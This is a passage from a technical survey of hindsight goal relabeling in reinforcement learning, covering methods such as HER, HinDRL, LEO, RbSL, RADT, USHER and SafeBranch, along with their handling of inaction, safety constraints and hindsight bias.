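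*ARCHER* (2018) argues that relabeling still introduces a bias because it treats the recorded action as the one the policy would have chosen for the new goal. To counter this, it gives relabeled transitions more aggressive rewards than real ones. The one-step update in the corridor doesn't use the action's probability, though the policy's behavior does determine which combinations of state and goal enter the buffer.

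### The original experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues began with a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to turn one random string of n bits into another. A DQN without relabeling solved it only up to 13 bits, or about 8,000 states. With relabeling, it solved the 50-bit version, which has about 10¹⁵ states.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. DDPG alone solved none of these tasks, but with relabeling it solved all three almost perfectly. But for the pick-up task, half of the training episodes started from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Without such a starting state, relabeling alone never succeeded in Nair and colleagues' version of the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop the recorded state if some of the goals lay on the table.

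The "future" strategy with k = 4 or 8 worked best, and it was the only one to solve the sliding task almost perfectly. Higher values of k did worse because too few transitions with the original goals remained. On a physical robot, the policy for picking up the box succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with noise in the observed box position, it succeeded in all five.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the distance between the box and the goal, which penalize pushing the box the wrong way. In some of these experiments, the robot learned not to touch the box at all. They do not specify whether those runs used relabeling, but DDPG failed on every task with these rewards, with or without relabeling. Relabeling failures as successes at other goals evidently does not always offset a penalty for clumsy movement.

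### What relabeling assumes

Relabeling requires a reward that the program can compute for any goal, including goals it never assigned. This is easy when the goal is a position for a box. It is harder when the goal is a task like washing the dishes, because many states satisfy it and one state may satisfy several goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses the dishes example.

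If the goal is a complete state, the robot has to reproduce every joint angle and velocity as well as the object's position. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) therefore pairs each relabeled goal with a query that specifies which coordinates have to match. Its default version draws these queries at random, so nobody has to label what each coordinate means.

The goal must also not affect the environment's dynamics. Suppose a delivery robot carries heavy parcels to the far end of a building and light ones to the near end. If the state doesn't include the parcel's weight, relabeling a light-parcel trip as a trip to the far end teaches the learner that the robot accelerates and brakes faster on far-end trips than it really does. Including the weight in the state removes this error.

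Finally, practice on the goals the agent reached has to carry over to the goal it is supposed to reach. In the corridor, a network that has learned to move right for goals 1, 2 and 3 will plausibly also move right for goal 6. But if there is a closed door between cells 3 and 4, the robot has to open it, and none of the relabeled goals trains the network to do that.

### Why a motionless agent gains little

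Suppose penalties have already taught an agent to stand still. The case against relabeling as a cure then runs as follows:

- Relabeling takes its new goals from the agent's own trajectory.
- A motionless agent's trajectory contains only its starting state.
- Every relabeled goal is therefore one that the agent had achieved before it did anything.
- Success at such a goal shows how to stay there, but not how to get anywhere else.

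Relabeling alone therefore cannot end complete inaction. If the agent is still moving, relabeling can keep it from becoming inactive, because each episode then provides a success that required action.

Relabeling may even reinforce inaction. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) adds an action to the bit-flipping puzzle that changes no bits and ends the game. Because the state stays the same, relabeling always counts this action as a success, and the agent may come to prefer it. The example doesn't isolate the effect of relabeling, however, because each step lowers the return by 1, so ending the game immediately gives a higher return than solving the puzzle when more than two bits are wrong.

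Their other example, in which a robot arm never touches the box it should push, avoids this complication. All relabeled goals are the box's original position, so every movement of the arm counts as a success. To fix this, Manela and Biess skip a relabeled transition if the state before it already satisfied the new goal. If the agent never moves, this filter removes every relabeled transition and leaves only the failures at the original goals. The data are then no longer misleading, but they still contain no successes to learn from.

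### Noise, old data and moving surroundings

Few agents stay completely still during training. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot took a uniformly random action 20 percent of the time and added a little noise to the rest. If a policy in the corridor always stays put, but the training program replaces one action in five with a random step left or right, the robot is typically about three cells from its start after 50 steps. Relabeling turns these attempts into successes at nearby goals, which the policy can build on to reach goals farther away.

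Relabeling also lets the agent learn more from the noise in its actions. In the opening example, the agent mostly learned from random attempts that inaction was better. But when such an attempt is relabeled with a goal it did reach, it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after its penalty, as long as repeating the actions would reach the goal again. However, random actions also cause accidents, and a designer who reduces the noise for safety, or adds a filter that overrides it, also reduces the supply of new goals.

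The noise must also change something that counts toward the goal, which random arm movements almost never did in the pick-and-place task.

Many penalized agents explore before they stop moving, as the island agent did, and data from this earlier policy can help for as long as it remains in the replay buffer. If HER stores each transition once with its original goal and four times with other goals, a buffer of one million transitions holds 4,000 episodes of 50 steps, so 4,000 motionless episodes would replace all the earlier movements. A separate buffer for old or demonstrated movements would prevent this, but the agent's recovery would then depend on the stored data as well as on relabeling.

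If the surroundings move, an agent can reach new states without acting, but relabeling those states as goals may teach it the wrong lesson. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng et al., 2025) gives the example of air hockey on a sloping table, where the agent should strike a puck to a target in the upper half. If the agent misses, the puck slides to the bottom. Relabeling then makes the bottom the goal and rewards the agent for missing. The agent learns something useful from waiting only if the surroundings carry the object to a place where somebody wants it.

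Chuck and colleagues therefore relabel only episodes in which the agent influenced the object. A learned model predicts how the object would have moved if the agent or another object had been absent. If the prediction differs enough from the actual movement, the method counts an interaction. It then looks for a chain of interactions from the agent's actions to the target object. This filter made learning up to four times as sample-efficient in simulated tasks, but it would reject every episode in which the agent doesn't move.

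The trivial successes may still be useful, because they teach the agent to leave an object alone once it is in the right place. But Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded starting positions that already satisfied the goal, so in their tasks the agent had to move the object first.

Training on the original goals alone can get an agent moving, even without relabeling. An agent that stands still away from the goal earns −1 at every step, so with γ = 0.98 the estimated value of standing still falls toward −50. If the critic's estimates for untried actions stay higher than that, the agent will eventually try them. Penalties can prevent this by lowering the estimates for movement too.

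### Taking goals from demonstrations

HER can produce an agent that is good at reaching states near its start but cannot complete the task. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov et al., 2022) addresses this by taking the new goals from successful demonstrations. Its method, HinDRL, samples states at random from all the demonstrations and uses them as goals to relabel both the demonstrations and the agent's trajectories. The reward for a transition is 1 if its next state is close enough to the chosen goal and 0 otherwise.

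HinDRL measures closeness by compressing each state into a few numbers that reflect progress through the task. An expert can design these features, or a network can learn them by matching corresponding moments in different demonstrations. The two versions performed almost equally well, but a network that didn't use the order of events did worse.

Davchev and colleagues tested HinDRL on a single-arm reaching task and three tasks in which two arms handle audio cables. Every method in the table had the same demonstrations. DPGfD, a successor of DDPGfD that adds a cloning loss, does no relabeling:

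| Task | Cloning | DPGfD | Relabeling with the agent's future states | HinDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target via two waypoints | 82% | 89% | 87% | 93% |
| Bring two cable tips together | 89% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Bring them together and align them | 58% | 84% | 23% | 91% |
| Insert the plug into the socket | 16% | 4% | 18% | 79% |

Relabeling with states from the same trajectory did much worse than no relabeling on the alignment task, though its success rate varied widely between runs. Easy goals near the start may have taken up training needed for the difficult part of the task. HinDRL's goals, by contrast, all lie on the way to a solution.

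The insertion results come from 55 demonstrations. With 10, HinDRL's success rate fell to 32 percent, and with one it fell to 13 percent, again with large differences between runs. DPGfD and ordinary relabeling never succeeded with 10 or fewer demonstrations.

HinDRL avoids the problem of the motionless agent because its goals no longer come only from the agent's trajectory. Changing the goals would not be enough on its own, because a motionless agent's transitions count as failures for every demonstrated state except those near the start. The useful successes come from the demonstrations, which show how to get from one of these states to the next.

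### Using the same experience for more goals

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, keep the usual relabeled data but use them to train the policy in two additional ways. Their learner looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[Q(s, a, g)] − α·E[−log π(a | s, g′)] − β·D_KL(π_prior ‖ π)

The α term is behavior cloning on relabeled data, where a is the recorded action and g′ is a goal the agent later reached. The β term keeps the policy close to π_prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL. The learner computes π_prior by averaging the actions that a delayed copy of the policy would take toward each goal visited in a trajectory.

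In the corridor, the robot has never reached cell 6, so cloning has no examples for that goal. But from cell 0, the visited goals 1, 2 and 3 all require moving right, and π_prior also favors moving right. From cell 2, goal 1 is to the left and goal 3 is to the right, so π_prior supports both directions and the choice depends on the critic. The approach assumes that all states satisfying the same goal are about equally good starting points for other goals. This may fail if, for example, a box is in the right place but the gripper is stuck behind it.

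Lei and colleagues report these success rates on simulated robot tasks:

| Task | DDPG with relabeling | SAC with relabeling | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box | 10% | 9% | 61% |
| Pick up a box | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| Reach with a robot hand | 23% | 18% | 76% |

Part of the gap reflects faster learning. Elsewhere, Lei and colleagues report that GCHR succeeds at pushing 99.5 percent of the time after training, and they estimate that it needs about two-thirds as many samples as DDPG with relabeling to reach a 45 percent success rate. They acknowledge that GCHR has no explicit exploration mechanism. If the agent stands still, the only goal it visits is its starting point, so both additional terms favor staying there.

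Matthews and colleagues update the estimates for every goal after each transition. Relabeling each transition with hundreds of goals would be slow, so their method, LEO, uses a network that takes only the state as input and outputs the Q-values of all actions for all goals at once. With 512 goals in Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds, LEO was only 34 percent slower than learning about one goal and 264 times as fast as relabeling with every goal. LEO needs a reward for each goal, but it doesn't need a map that assigns a single goal to each state.

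The disadvantage is that the network has to divide its capacity among all the goals, and LEO did worse than simpler methods on some easy ones. A variant called Dual LEO therefore trains a second network that does receive the goal, and chooses actions using a weighted average of the two networks' Q-values:

α·Q_all goals + (1 − α)·Q_one goal

Suppose the agent picks up coal by accident while pursuing something else. The all-goals network learns roughly how to do it again. When coal becomes the assigned goal, that network's estimates lead to a few successes, and the other network learns from those. After a billion steps, Dual LEO collected coal in 57 percent of attempts, while the same base algorithm without LEO never did.

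LEO had a clear advantage in the full game, but in a simpler version with 136 goals, it did worse than its base algorithm with ordinary relabeling. LEO also needs a finite list of goals, and its updates cannot create experience that the agent never had. A motionless agent's transitions would be failures for nearly all of the 512 goals. Dual LEO would not assign this agent the harder goals, because Matthews and colleagues assign only goals that the agent has achieved at least once.

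### Relabeling robot attempts in words

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Relabeling is harder for these models because there is no simple rule for turning a failed attempt into an instruction that the attempt satisfied. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to generate such an instruction from video of the attempt.

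The method, LfH, extends group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the robot attempt the same instruction several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none is better than average and the policy does not change. When a group's average success falls below 0.8, LfH picks one of its failed attempts and gives the model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put tape there, the new instruction might be to put the tape in the bowl. The model then grades every attempt in the group on this instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases.

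GRPO is not off-policy, so LfH has to correct for the change of instruction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², which leaves almost no learning signal. LfH instead uses only the current step's ratio. This introduces a small bias, but the median ratio was 0.94.

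On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, LfH reached GRPO's final performance in 6 training steps, while GRPO took about 30. On a physical robot, the starting policy never put the green container in the bowl and often grasped the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, the success rate was 56 percent with LfH and 22 percent with GRPO.

The clearest evidence that the new instructions matter comes from a simulated task of closing a microwave. The starting policy never succeeded, and GRPO alone made no progress. LfH eventually reached 94 percent, although its early labels described other actions, such as opening the door or putting a mug inside. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups but kept the attempts and rewards the same, the success rate was 0 percent.

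LfH also has to filter out trivial successes. The model can answer "Nothing" if the robot touched no object, and LfH then discards the label. Without this option, idle attempts became noisy positive examples and the robot learned more slowly. Xu and colleagues varied the randomness of the robot's movements and found that too little randomness limited exploration, while too much made the attempts incoherent. They list repetitive behavior as a limitation because it leaves few new instructions to find. If every attempt in a group is idle, the model should answer "Nothing" each time, and GRPO still has only zero rewards to compare.

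## Relabeling when some states must be avoided

Relabeling a failed attempt changes its goal, and therefore its rewards, but doesn't undo any collisions. If a robot knocks over and breaks a glass on its way to the wrong place, making that place the goal turns the attempt into a success, even though the robot broke the glass.

Suppose a robot arm pushes a cube across a table in four steps, hits a glass at step 2 and misses the target. The program relabels the attempt with the cube's final position as the goal:

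| Step | Reward, original goal | Reward, new goal | Cost, either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If going around the glass takes six steps, that path has a return of −5, compared with −3 for the path through the glass. A learner that ignores the cost column will learn the path through the glass. If it subtracts λ times the cost, the safe path becomes better once λ exceeds 2. Behavior cloning on relabeled data has no such correction, because it copies the recorded push regardless of its cost.

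Relabeling can also make a forbidden state the goal. If the cube comes to rest against the glass, that position becomes the goal, and the learner trains on the push as a success.

### Relabeling only the attempts that end safely

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, address the problem of forbidden goals directly. Their method, RbSL, learns from recorded data and adds the position of the unsafe area O to the state. Its relabeling rule depends on s_T, the last state of the trajectory:

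- If s_T is outside O, replace the goal with one that a later state of the trajectory satisfies, and recompute the reward.
- If s_T is inside O, keep the original goal and reward.

The rule checks only the last state, so a trajectory that crosses the unsafe area still becomes a successful example. This matters less if the obstacle is solid, because a robot that pushes against it tends to get stuck there. But Cao and colleagues also apply a penalty when the robot or object comes within a small margin of the obstacle, and a path through this margin can end safely and be eligible for relabeling.

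RbSL therefore needs a second safeguard. It trains one policy to reach goals by cloning, with more weight on short routes and on actions the critic rates highly. As in Recovery RL, a separate recovery policy takes over when a cost critic's estimate for the proposed action, Q_C(s, a, g), exceeds a threshold. But RbSL's recovery policy also learns to pursue the goal, with a large multiplier on the predicted cost, because a policy that only retreated could leave the robot moving back and forth in front of the obstacle.

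The recovery policy trains on trajectories that reached the goal and incurred some cost. Cao and colleagues set the cost of the last unsafe step before a safe one to zero, so the learner isn't penalized for leaving the unsafe area. They use the same symbol for the switching threshold and the cost limit per episode, which is 1.5. Under their formula, Q_C never exceeds 1, so the switch must use a lower threshold in practice, or the recovery policy would never act.

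RbSL was tested on reaching, pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks with a randomly placed obstacle, using different mixtures of expert and random data. Its average success rate was 73 percent at an average cost of 1.2. No other method averaged a success rate above 65 percent or a cost below 2.0. However, RbSL exceeded the cost limit on the pushing and pick-and-place tasks when 80 or 90 percent of the data were random, with costs above 2. On the sliding task, GoFAR, a method without safety constraints, succeeded more often overall.

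In a second simulator, RbSL pushed an object to its goal in 97 percent of attempts, compared with 78 percent for WGCSL, the cloning method its goal policy is based on. RbSL also had a lower cost, 0.98 compared with 1.49. Avoiding the obstacle helped the robot finish this task because a collision usually blocked the way.

### Relabeling the regions to avoid

Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, object that solid obstacles make the problem too easy. If nothing can pass through the obstacle, every recorded trajectory that reached its goal must have gone around it, so a learner that copies successful trajectories learns avoidance without separate training. They instead used regions that the agent can enter but shouldn't, like a road with construction work.

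Their method, RADT, relabels these regions as well as the goal. It doesn't matter whether the agent was trying to avoid a region. If its path missed the region, the path shows one way of missing it. RADT prepares each recorded trajectory in three steps:

1. Make the last state the goal.
2. Draw random boxes and check whether the trajectory entered any of them. Set a label z to 1 if it missed them all and to 0 otherwise.
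3. Copy the trajectory and draw new boxes until the label has the opposite value.

Each trajectory thus appears twice with the same states and actions, once with boxes it did not enter and once with at least one box it did. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, receives the label, the boxes and the goal as a prompt and learns to predict the recorded actions. After training, the user always sets z to 1 and supplies the actual goal and regions.

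RADT needs no reward or cost function, but the program still has to test whether a state lies inside a box. It does this while preparing the data instead of in the training objective.

The label favors avoidance but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose half the recorded trajectories from a certain state to the goal pass to the left of a region and half pass to the right. The left ones miss the region 90 percent of the time and the right ones 30 percent. Among the trajectories that missed it, 75 percent went left (0.45 out of 0.60). Asking for z = 1 therefore shifts the prediction toward the left, but a quarter of the examples with that label still go right.

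### RADT against retrained methods

Li and Zitnik first tested RADT on a simulated arm that had to reach a point while avoiding a box. The training data were two million steps of random movement. RADT trained with boxes up to 0.16 wide and then faced boxes up to 0.24 wide without retraining. The other methods know the size of the box only through their cost function, so Li and Zitnik retrained them for each width. AM-Lag combines goal-conditioned Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives the share of time steps spent inside the box, followed by the success rate:

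| Box width | RADT | AM-Lag | RbSL | WGCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9% / 98.9% | 1.1% / 95.0% | 36.2% / 99.4% | 46.2% / 100% |
| 0.18 | 10.7% / 97.8% | 11.0% / 95.0% | 48.4% / 100% | 51.3% / 99.4% |
| 0.20 | 16.4% / 98.3% | 25.5% / 95.5% | 57.1% / 100% | 58.8% / 100% |
| 0.22 | 24.7% / 98.9% | 38.7% / 94.4% | 64.0% / 99.0% | 69.9% / 99.4% |
| 0.24 | 40.9% / 100% | 45.7% / 96.4% | 70.1% / 100% | 72.9% / 98.9% |

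At a width of 0.16, AM-Lag had the lower cost and RADT the higher success rate. From 0.20 upward, RADT was better on both measures, even though AM-Lag had trained on each width. But at 0.24, RADT's arm still spent two-fifths of its time inside the box.

RbSL reached nearly every goal but mostly failed to avoid the box. It did much worse here than in Cao and colleagues' tests, possibly because its recovery policy learns only from trajectories that earned a reward, and random movement produces few of these. The box was also no longer solid, so trajectories that went straight through it could reach the goal.

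When cost is measured as a share of time, an arm can lower it by spending extra time outside the box. An arm that spends 5 of 20 steps in the box scores 25 percent, but if it stays outside for another 30 steps, it scores 10 percent. Li and Zitnik chose this measure because total cost instead favors rushing straight through the box. To avoid favoring agents that hardly move, they tested the version of each trained model that had the lowest cost among those with a success rate within 5 percentage points of the best.

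They also tested RADT in mazes with circular regions to avoid. In a U-shaped maze with one region, RADT spent 1.5 percent of its time in the region and reached the goal in 93 percent of episodes, compared with 2.5 and 89 percent for AM-Lag. RADT was then trained with three regions and tested with seven, against an AM-Lag agent trained with seven. Both spent 12.7 percent of their time in the regions, but RADT reached the goal in 83 percent of episodes and AM-Lag in 78 percent. In two mazes with dead ends, RADT always had the higher success rate and usually spent a similar share of its time in the regions. With 20 regions in the U-shaped maze, RADT succeeded more often than AM-Lag but spent 29 percent of its time in the regions, compared with 24 percent for AM-Lag.

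In the U-shaped maze with seven regions to avoid, RbSL reached the goal in only 0.2 percent of episodes, yet it spent 24 percent of its time in those regions. A low success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is being careful.

A stricter test ended the episode as soon as the agent entered a region it was supposed to avoid. In the U-shaped maze, RADT failed in 10 percent of episodes with one such region, 34 percent with three and 59 percent with seven. AM-Lag's figures were 11, 34 and 56 percent. Neither method would be acceptable for a robot that must never enter such a region.

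### What the labels contribute

Li and Zitnik removed parts of RADT to see which ones mattered. These are the results for the arm with a box width of 0.16:

| Version | Time in box | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% | 98.9% |
| No markers before the regions and the goal | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| Original boxes instead of relabeled ones | 37.2% | 98.3% |
| Box positions without sizes | 46.4% | 98.0% |
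| No label, trained only on boxes the path missed | 61.4% | 91.7% |
| No boxes in the prompt | 61.9% | 90.0% |
| No label, trained on all data | 62.9% | 92.1% |

Training only on successful avoidance was almost as bad as leaving the boxes out. This is surprising because, in principle, successful examples alone show which actions avoid a box. The failures may mainly help the network learn to take the boxes into account. RADT also trains the network to predict whether the current state is inside a box. With only successful examples the answer is always no, so the network learns nothing from this task.

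RADT also worked in a simulation of mouse heart development, where each action switches a gene on or off and the cell must reach a target state. From one starting state, the cell always passed through a certain intermediate state until the researchers marked that state as one to avoid. RADT then always took a longer route around it. In another case, the state to avoid was the starting state. RADT spent three steps there instead of five and then reached the target. Treating avoidance as a preference has an advantage here, because a strict rule against being in that state would have made the task impossible.

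Li and Zitnik also ran a version of RbSL adapted to this simulation. In two of the three cases, it reached the target in at least 98 percent of episodes when there was no state to avoid, but never when there was one. They note that it may have been sitting still or wandering. The adaptation was crude, so this is weak evidence about RbSL.

### When relabeling hides bad luck

In the cases so far, a trajectory's outcome has depended mostly on the agent's actions. If chance also plays a part, relabeling introduces hindsight bias, because it selects the attempts that turned out well.

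Suppose a robot can reach the far side of a gap by crossing a ledge in one step or taking a detour of 20 steps. The detour always works, but the robot has a 30 percent chance of falling off the ledge, and if it falls it can't get back up. Reaching the far side gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The expected return is 0.70 for the ledge and about 0.83 for the detour, so the robot should take the detour.

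Suppose hindsight relabeling replaces the goal of each of 100 attempts to cross the ledge with the place where the attempt ended. The 70 safe crossings get the far side as their goal, and the 30 falls get the bottom. Every relabeled attempt whose goal is the far side succeeded, so the learner estimates that crossing is worth 1.00. The falls are still in the data, but only as successful attempts to reach the bottom.

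Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the general form of this error. In simplified notation, if P(g | ·) is the probability that relabeling will choose g as the goal, then

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

For the far side, P(g | s, a) is 0.7. A safe crossing therefore appears with probability 0.7 × 1/0.7 = 1, and a fall with probability 0.3 × 0/0.7 = 0.

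In practice, the copies stored with the original goal reduce this bias. If every attempt was aimed at the far side and the program adds k relabeled copies of each, the estimated success rate is

p(1 + k) / [p(1 + k) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.7 and k = 4, this gives 0.92. The robot still prefers the ledge. A goal-conditioned cost critic trained on the same data would estimate the risk of falling at 8 percent instead of 30. One remedy is to train the cost critic only on original goals, so that relabeling helps the robot learn where it can go without changing the estimated risk.

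Q-learning can correct for some kinds of luck. If a robot crosses the ledge and then wanders before reaching its goal, Q-learning can replace the wandering with the best action from each state. It can also handle slips that the robot usually recovers from, because these still appear in trajectories that reach the goal. But it can't correct for falls that end the attempt if the data never include a fall from an attempt labeled with the far side as its goal. Choosing the best next action doesn't help in that case, because the data for that goal contain only next states in which the robot didn't fall.

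*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that relabeling causes no such bias in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, which helps explain why relabeling works so well on them.

They also prove that hindsight relabeling fails if the agent has an action that sends it to a random place and freezes it there. In a world with 100 places, this action reaches a given goal only 1 percent of the time, but relabeling makes every use of it look like a success. In their experiments, the agent learned to always choose this action. It then stays motionless for the rest of the episode, even though no penalty discourages it from moving.

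With continuous goals, a relabeled goal almost never equals the assigned goal exactly. Schramm and colleagues prove that a critic is therefore unbiased when the two goals are equal, provided it takes them as separate inputs and satisfies its update equation exactly. But a neural network generalizes between nearby goals, so the bias can persist until the learner has gathered a lot of data.

### Correcting the bias

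USHER keeps relabeling but changes how much each example counts. It draws a fraction α of the new goals at random from all possible goals and the rest from the trajectory's future. Each example then gets the weight

W = P(g | s, a) / [α·P(g | s, a) + (1 − α)·P(g | s′)]

Suppose α = 0.5 in the ledge example. Safe crossings make up 85 percent of the examples for the far side and get a weight of 0.82, while falls make up 15 percent and get a weight of 2. The weighted shares are 0.70 and 0.30, which match the true probabilities. USHER has to estimate the probabilities in W with a second network, so errors in those estimates make the correction less accurate.

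Large weights make training unstable, so Schramm and colleagues cap them. They used α = 0.01 for the Q-values, which would give a fall a weight of 100 without the cap, but found that a cap of about 1.3 worked best. At that cap, a fall counts for far less than it should, which makes rare, irreversible accidents hard for the method to handle. They report that the bias is negligible in most environments when the cap is above 2.

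In tests that included driving with random steering errors and crossing at a traffic light, USHER counteracted the bias without making learning slower or less stable. In a grid where the short route had a 75 percent chance of disabling the robot, a robot trained with ordinary relabeling took that route and succeeded less often than one trained with Q-learning without relabeling.

Blier and Ollivier's unbiased methods don't relabel goals, but their estimates vary more from sample to sample. Schramm and colleagues argue that the proof for another correction, BHER, is faulty because it assumes that the next state is independent of the relabeled goal. This assumption fails in the ledge example, because if we know that the relabeled goal is the far side, we also know that the robot didn't fall.

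Hindsight bias makes risky actions look better, so it could lead an overly cautious agent to act again. But it raises their estimated value most where chance does the most harm, which makes it a poor substitute for a correct estimate. RADT has a similar weakness, because conditioning on z = 1 selects all trajectories that avoided a region, including those that avoided it by luck.

### Safety first or task first

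Designers can also train an agent to stay safe before it learns to reach goals. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first use a simulator to train a policy whose only purpose is to keep the system safe. The policy's critics estimate how many steps it would need to return the system to a safe region, averaged over the worst 10 percent of outcomes. The agent then learns to reach goals with hindsight relabeling, and the safety policy takes over whenever the estimate is too high.

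One test was a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target position. Doing nothing isn't safe, because the pole falls. The agent with the safety policy reached about 70 percent of its goals and made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 training steps, with none in some runs. An agent trained with relabeling but no safety policy reached 98 percent of its goals. On a simulated drone, the agent with the safety policy made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps and reached almost as many goals as the agent without it, though with more variation between runs.

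The cart's lower success rate is a partial form of inaction. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that some goals lie near the ends of the track, which the safety policy keeps the cart away from. The severity of the problem depends on the threshold for switching policies. When the safety policy took over whenever it would need more than 30 steps to recover, no run had a violation, but the cart reached very few goals. With a threshold of 70, it reached more goals but made many more mistakes. The best compromise was to switch to the safety policy at 70 and back to the goal policy at 30.

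The result also depended on the safety training. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. With the compromise thresholds, every mistake on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch to it had come too late.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, teach the task first. For a robot arm that pushes a cube, they train a baseline policy with relabeling and no regard for an obstacle in the way. A second policy then learns to stay as close as possible to the baseline while meeting a safety requirement:

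minimize E‖π_safe(s) − π_base(s)‖² subject to E[Q_safe] ≥ Γ

Q_safe is the expected discounted number of safe steps, and Γ corresponds to requiring at least 95 percent of steps to be safe. The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero and changes slowly, so the new policy first copies the baseline and then gradually becomes safer.

After this correction, the arm pushed the cube to its target without touching the obstacle in about 80 percent of attempts. Earlier safe learning methods trained from scratch never succeeded. CPO and a method that adjusts unsafe actions stayed below 30 percent even when they started from a clone of the baseline. The baseline itself, with such an adjustment added directly, reached about 50 percent.

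The objective doesn't reward the task, so the arm keeps moving only because it has to stay close to the baseline. This works if the arm starts to turn early. Suppose the baseline moves straight ahead at speed 1. Adding a sideways speed of 0.2 gives a squared distance from the baseline of only 0.04. But right in front of the obstacle, stopping gives a squared distance of 1 and moving sideways at full speed gives 2, so stopping would be the closer safe action. The arm in the experiment learned a curved path and avoided getting stuck there.

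Teaching safety first risks inaction, because the safety policy may rule out states that the agent needs to cross. If the agent learns the task first, it may violate safety rules during training, and afterward too if the correction is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues took half of the training actions from the baseline policy, which ignores danger. In another of their tasks, which used a running robot, the baseline broke the safety rules at almost every step. They say that they aim to produce a safe policy, which is different from keeping the agent safe during training.

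The success rates of 70 and 80 percent come from different tasks, so they don't show which order is better. In a simulator, early violations do no harm, and teaching the task first gives the agent successes to build on. If the agent has to practice on a real machine, teaching safety first is easier to justify, provided a simulator is available to train the safety policy beforehand.

### Removing a warning from the prompt

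Relabeling can change inputs other than the goal. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to household agents that run on a vision-language model. Such an agent may finish a task but create a hazard on the way, such as by leaving a stove on.

When an attempt violates a safety rule in SafeBranch, a separate critic model finds the step responsible and writes a short warning. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent chooses again with the warning in its prompt. SafeBranch then deletes the warning and stores the new action as the agent's response to the original situation. It stores the unsafe action in the same record, so the two choices differ at exactly one point. Training makes the safe choice more probable than the unsafe one.

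The warning has to be deleted because the agent won't have the critic's help after training, but deleting it can remove the reason for an action. If only the warning mentioned that a plate was dirty, the agent would learn from the training example to wipe plates for no visible reason. SafeBranch therefore uses a language model to discard pairs in which the safe action depends on facts that appear only in the warning.

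The agent safely completed 9 of 32 test tasks, up from 1, while its total completions fell from 21 to 19. On tasks with unfamiliar target objects, its safe completion rate rose from 5 to 47 percent, while its overall completion rate fell from 80 to 69 percent.

Lee and colleagues compared this with the simpler method of imitating only the safe actions, which gave 7 safe completions out of 32. Most of the gain on these tasks therefore didn't require the unsafe alternatives. But the imitating agent could get stuck. In one task, it correctly wiped a plate before putting a peach on it, then kept trying to place the peach and never declared the task finished.

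They also trained an agent to prefer whole safe attempts over whole unsafe ones, and report that it often became safe by avoiding progress. The figures support this only in part. On tasks with an added distracting object, its completion rate fell from 90 percent before training to 61 percent after. On the 32 main tasks, it completed 21, the same number as before, and none of them safely. Comparing whole attempts doesn't identify which of their many differences made one safe.

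SafeBranch needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state, and Lee and colleagues haven't tested it on a physical robot. For accidents that nobody can undo, they suggest that a person stop the unsafe action before the robot carries it out and record a safe one in its place.

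## Whether the demonstrator's caution passes into the learned policy

People who demonstrate a task near something fragile usually leave more room than they need to. A learner trained on their recordings may do the same, even when a shorter path would earn more reward and stay within the cost limit. This is inherited conservatism, meaning caution that comes from the data or the starting policy and that neither the reward nor the cost limit requires.

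### A test for inherited conservatism

Careful behavior doesn't show that a policy inherited its caution, because the task may require the care. The test is to keep the task, the reward, the cost limit d and the learning algorithm fixed, change only how cautious the demonstrator is, and compare the trained policies. Suppose π_timid learned from a cautious demonstrator and π_bold from a daring one. The caution is inherited if

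J_R(π_timid) < J_R(π_bold) and J_C(π_timid) < J_C(π_bold) ≤ d

The condition J_C(π_bold) ≤ d excludes cases where the limit makes the timid policy's caution necessary. Suppose the limit is 5, the bold policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and the timid policy earns 7 at a cost of 1. The timid policy is too cautious because it earns 3 less reward than a policy that also stays within the limit. If the bold policy's cost were 6, it would break the limit, and the comparison would not show that the timid policy was too cautious.

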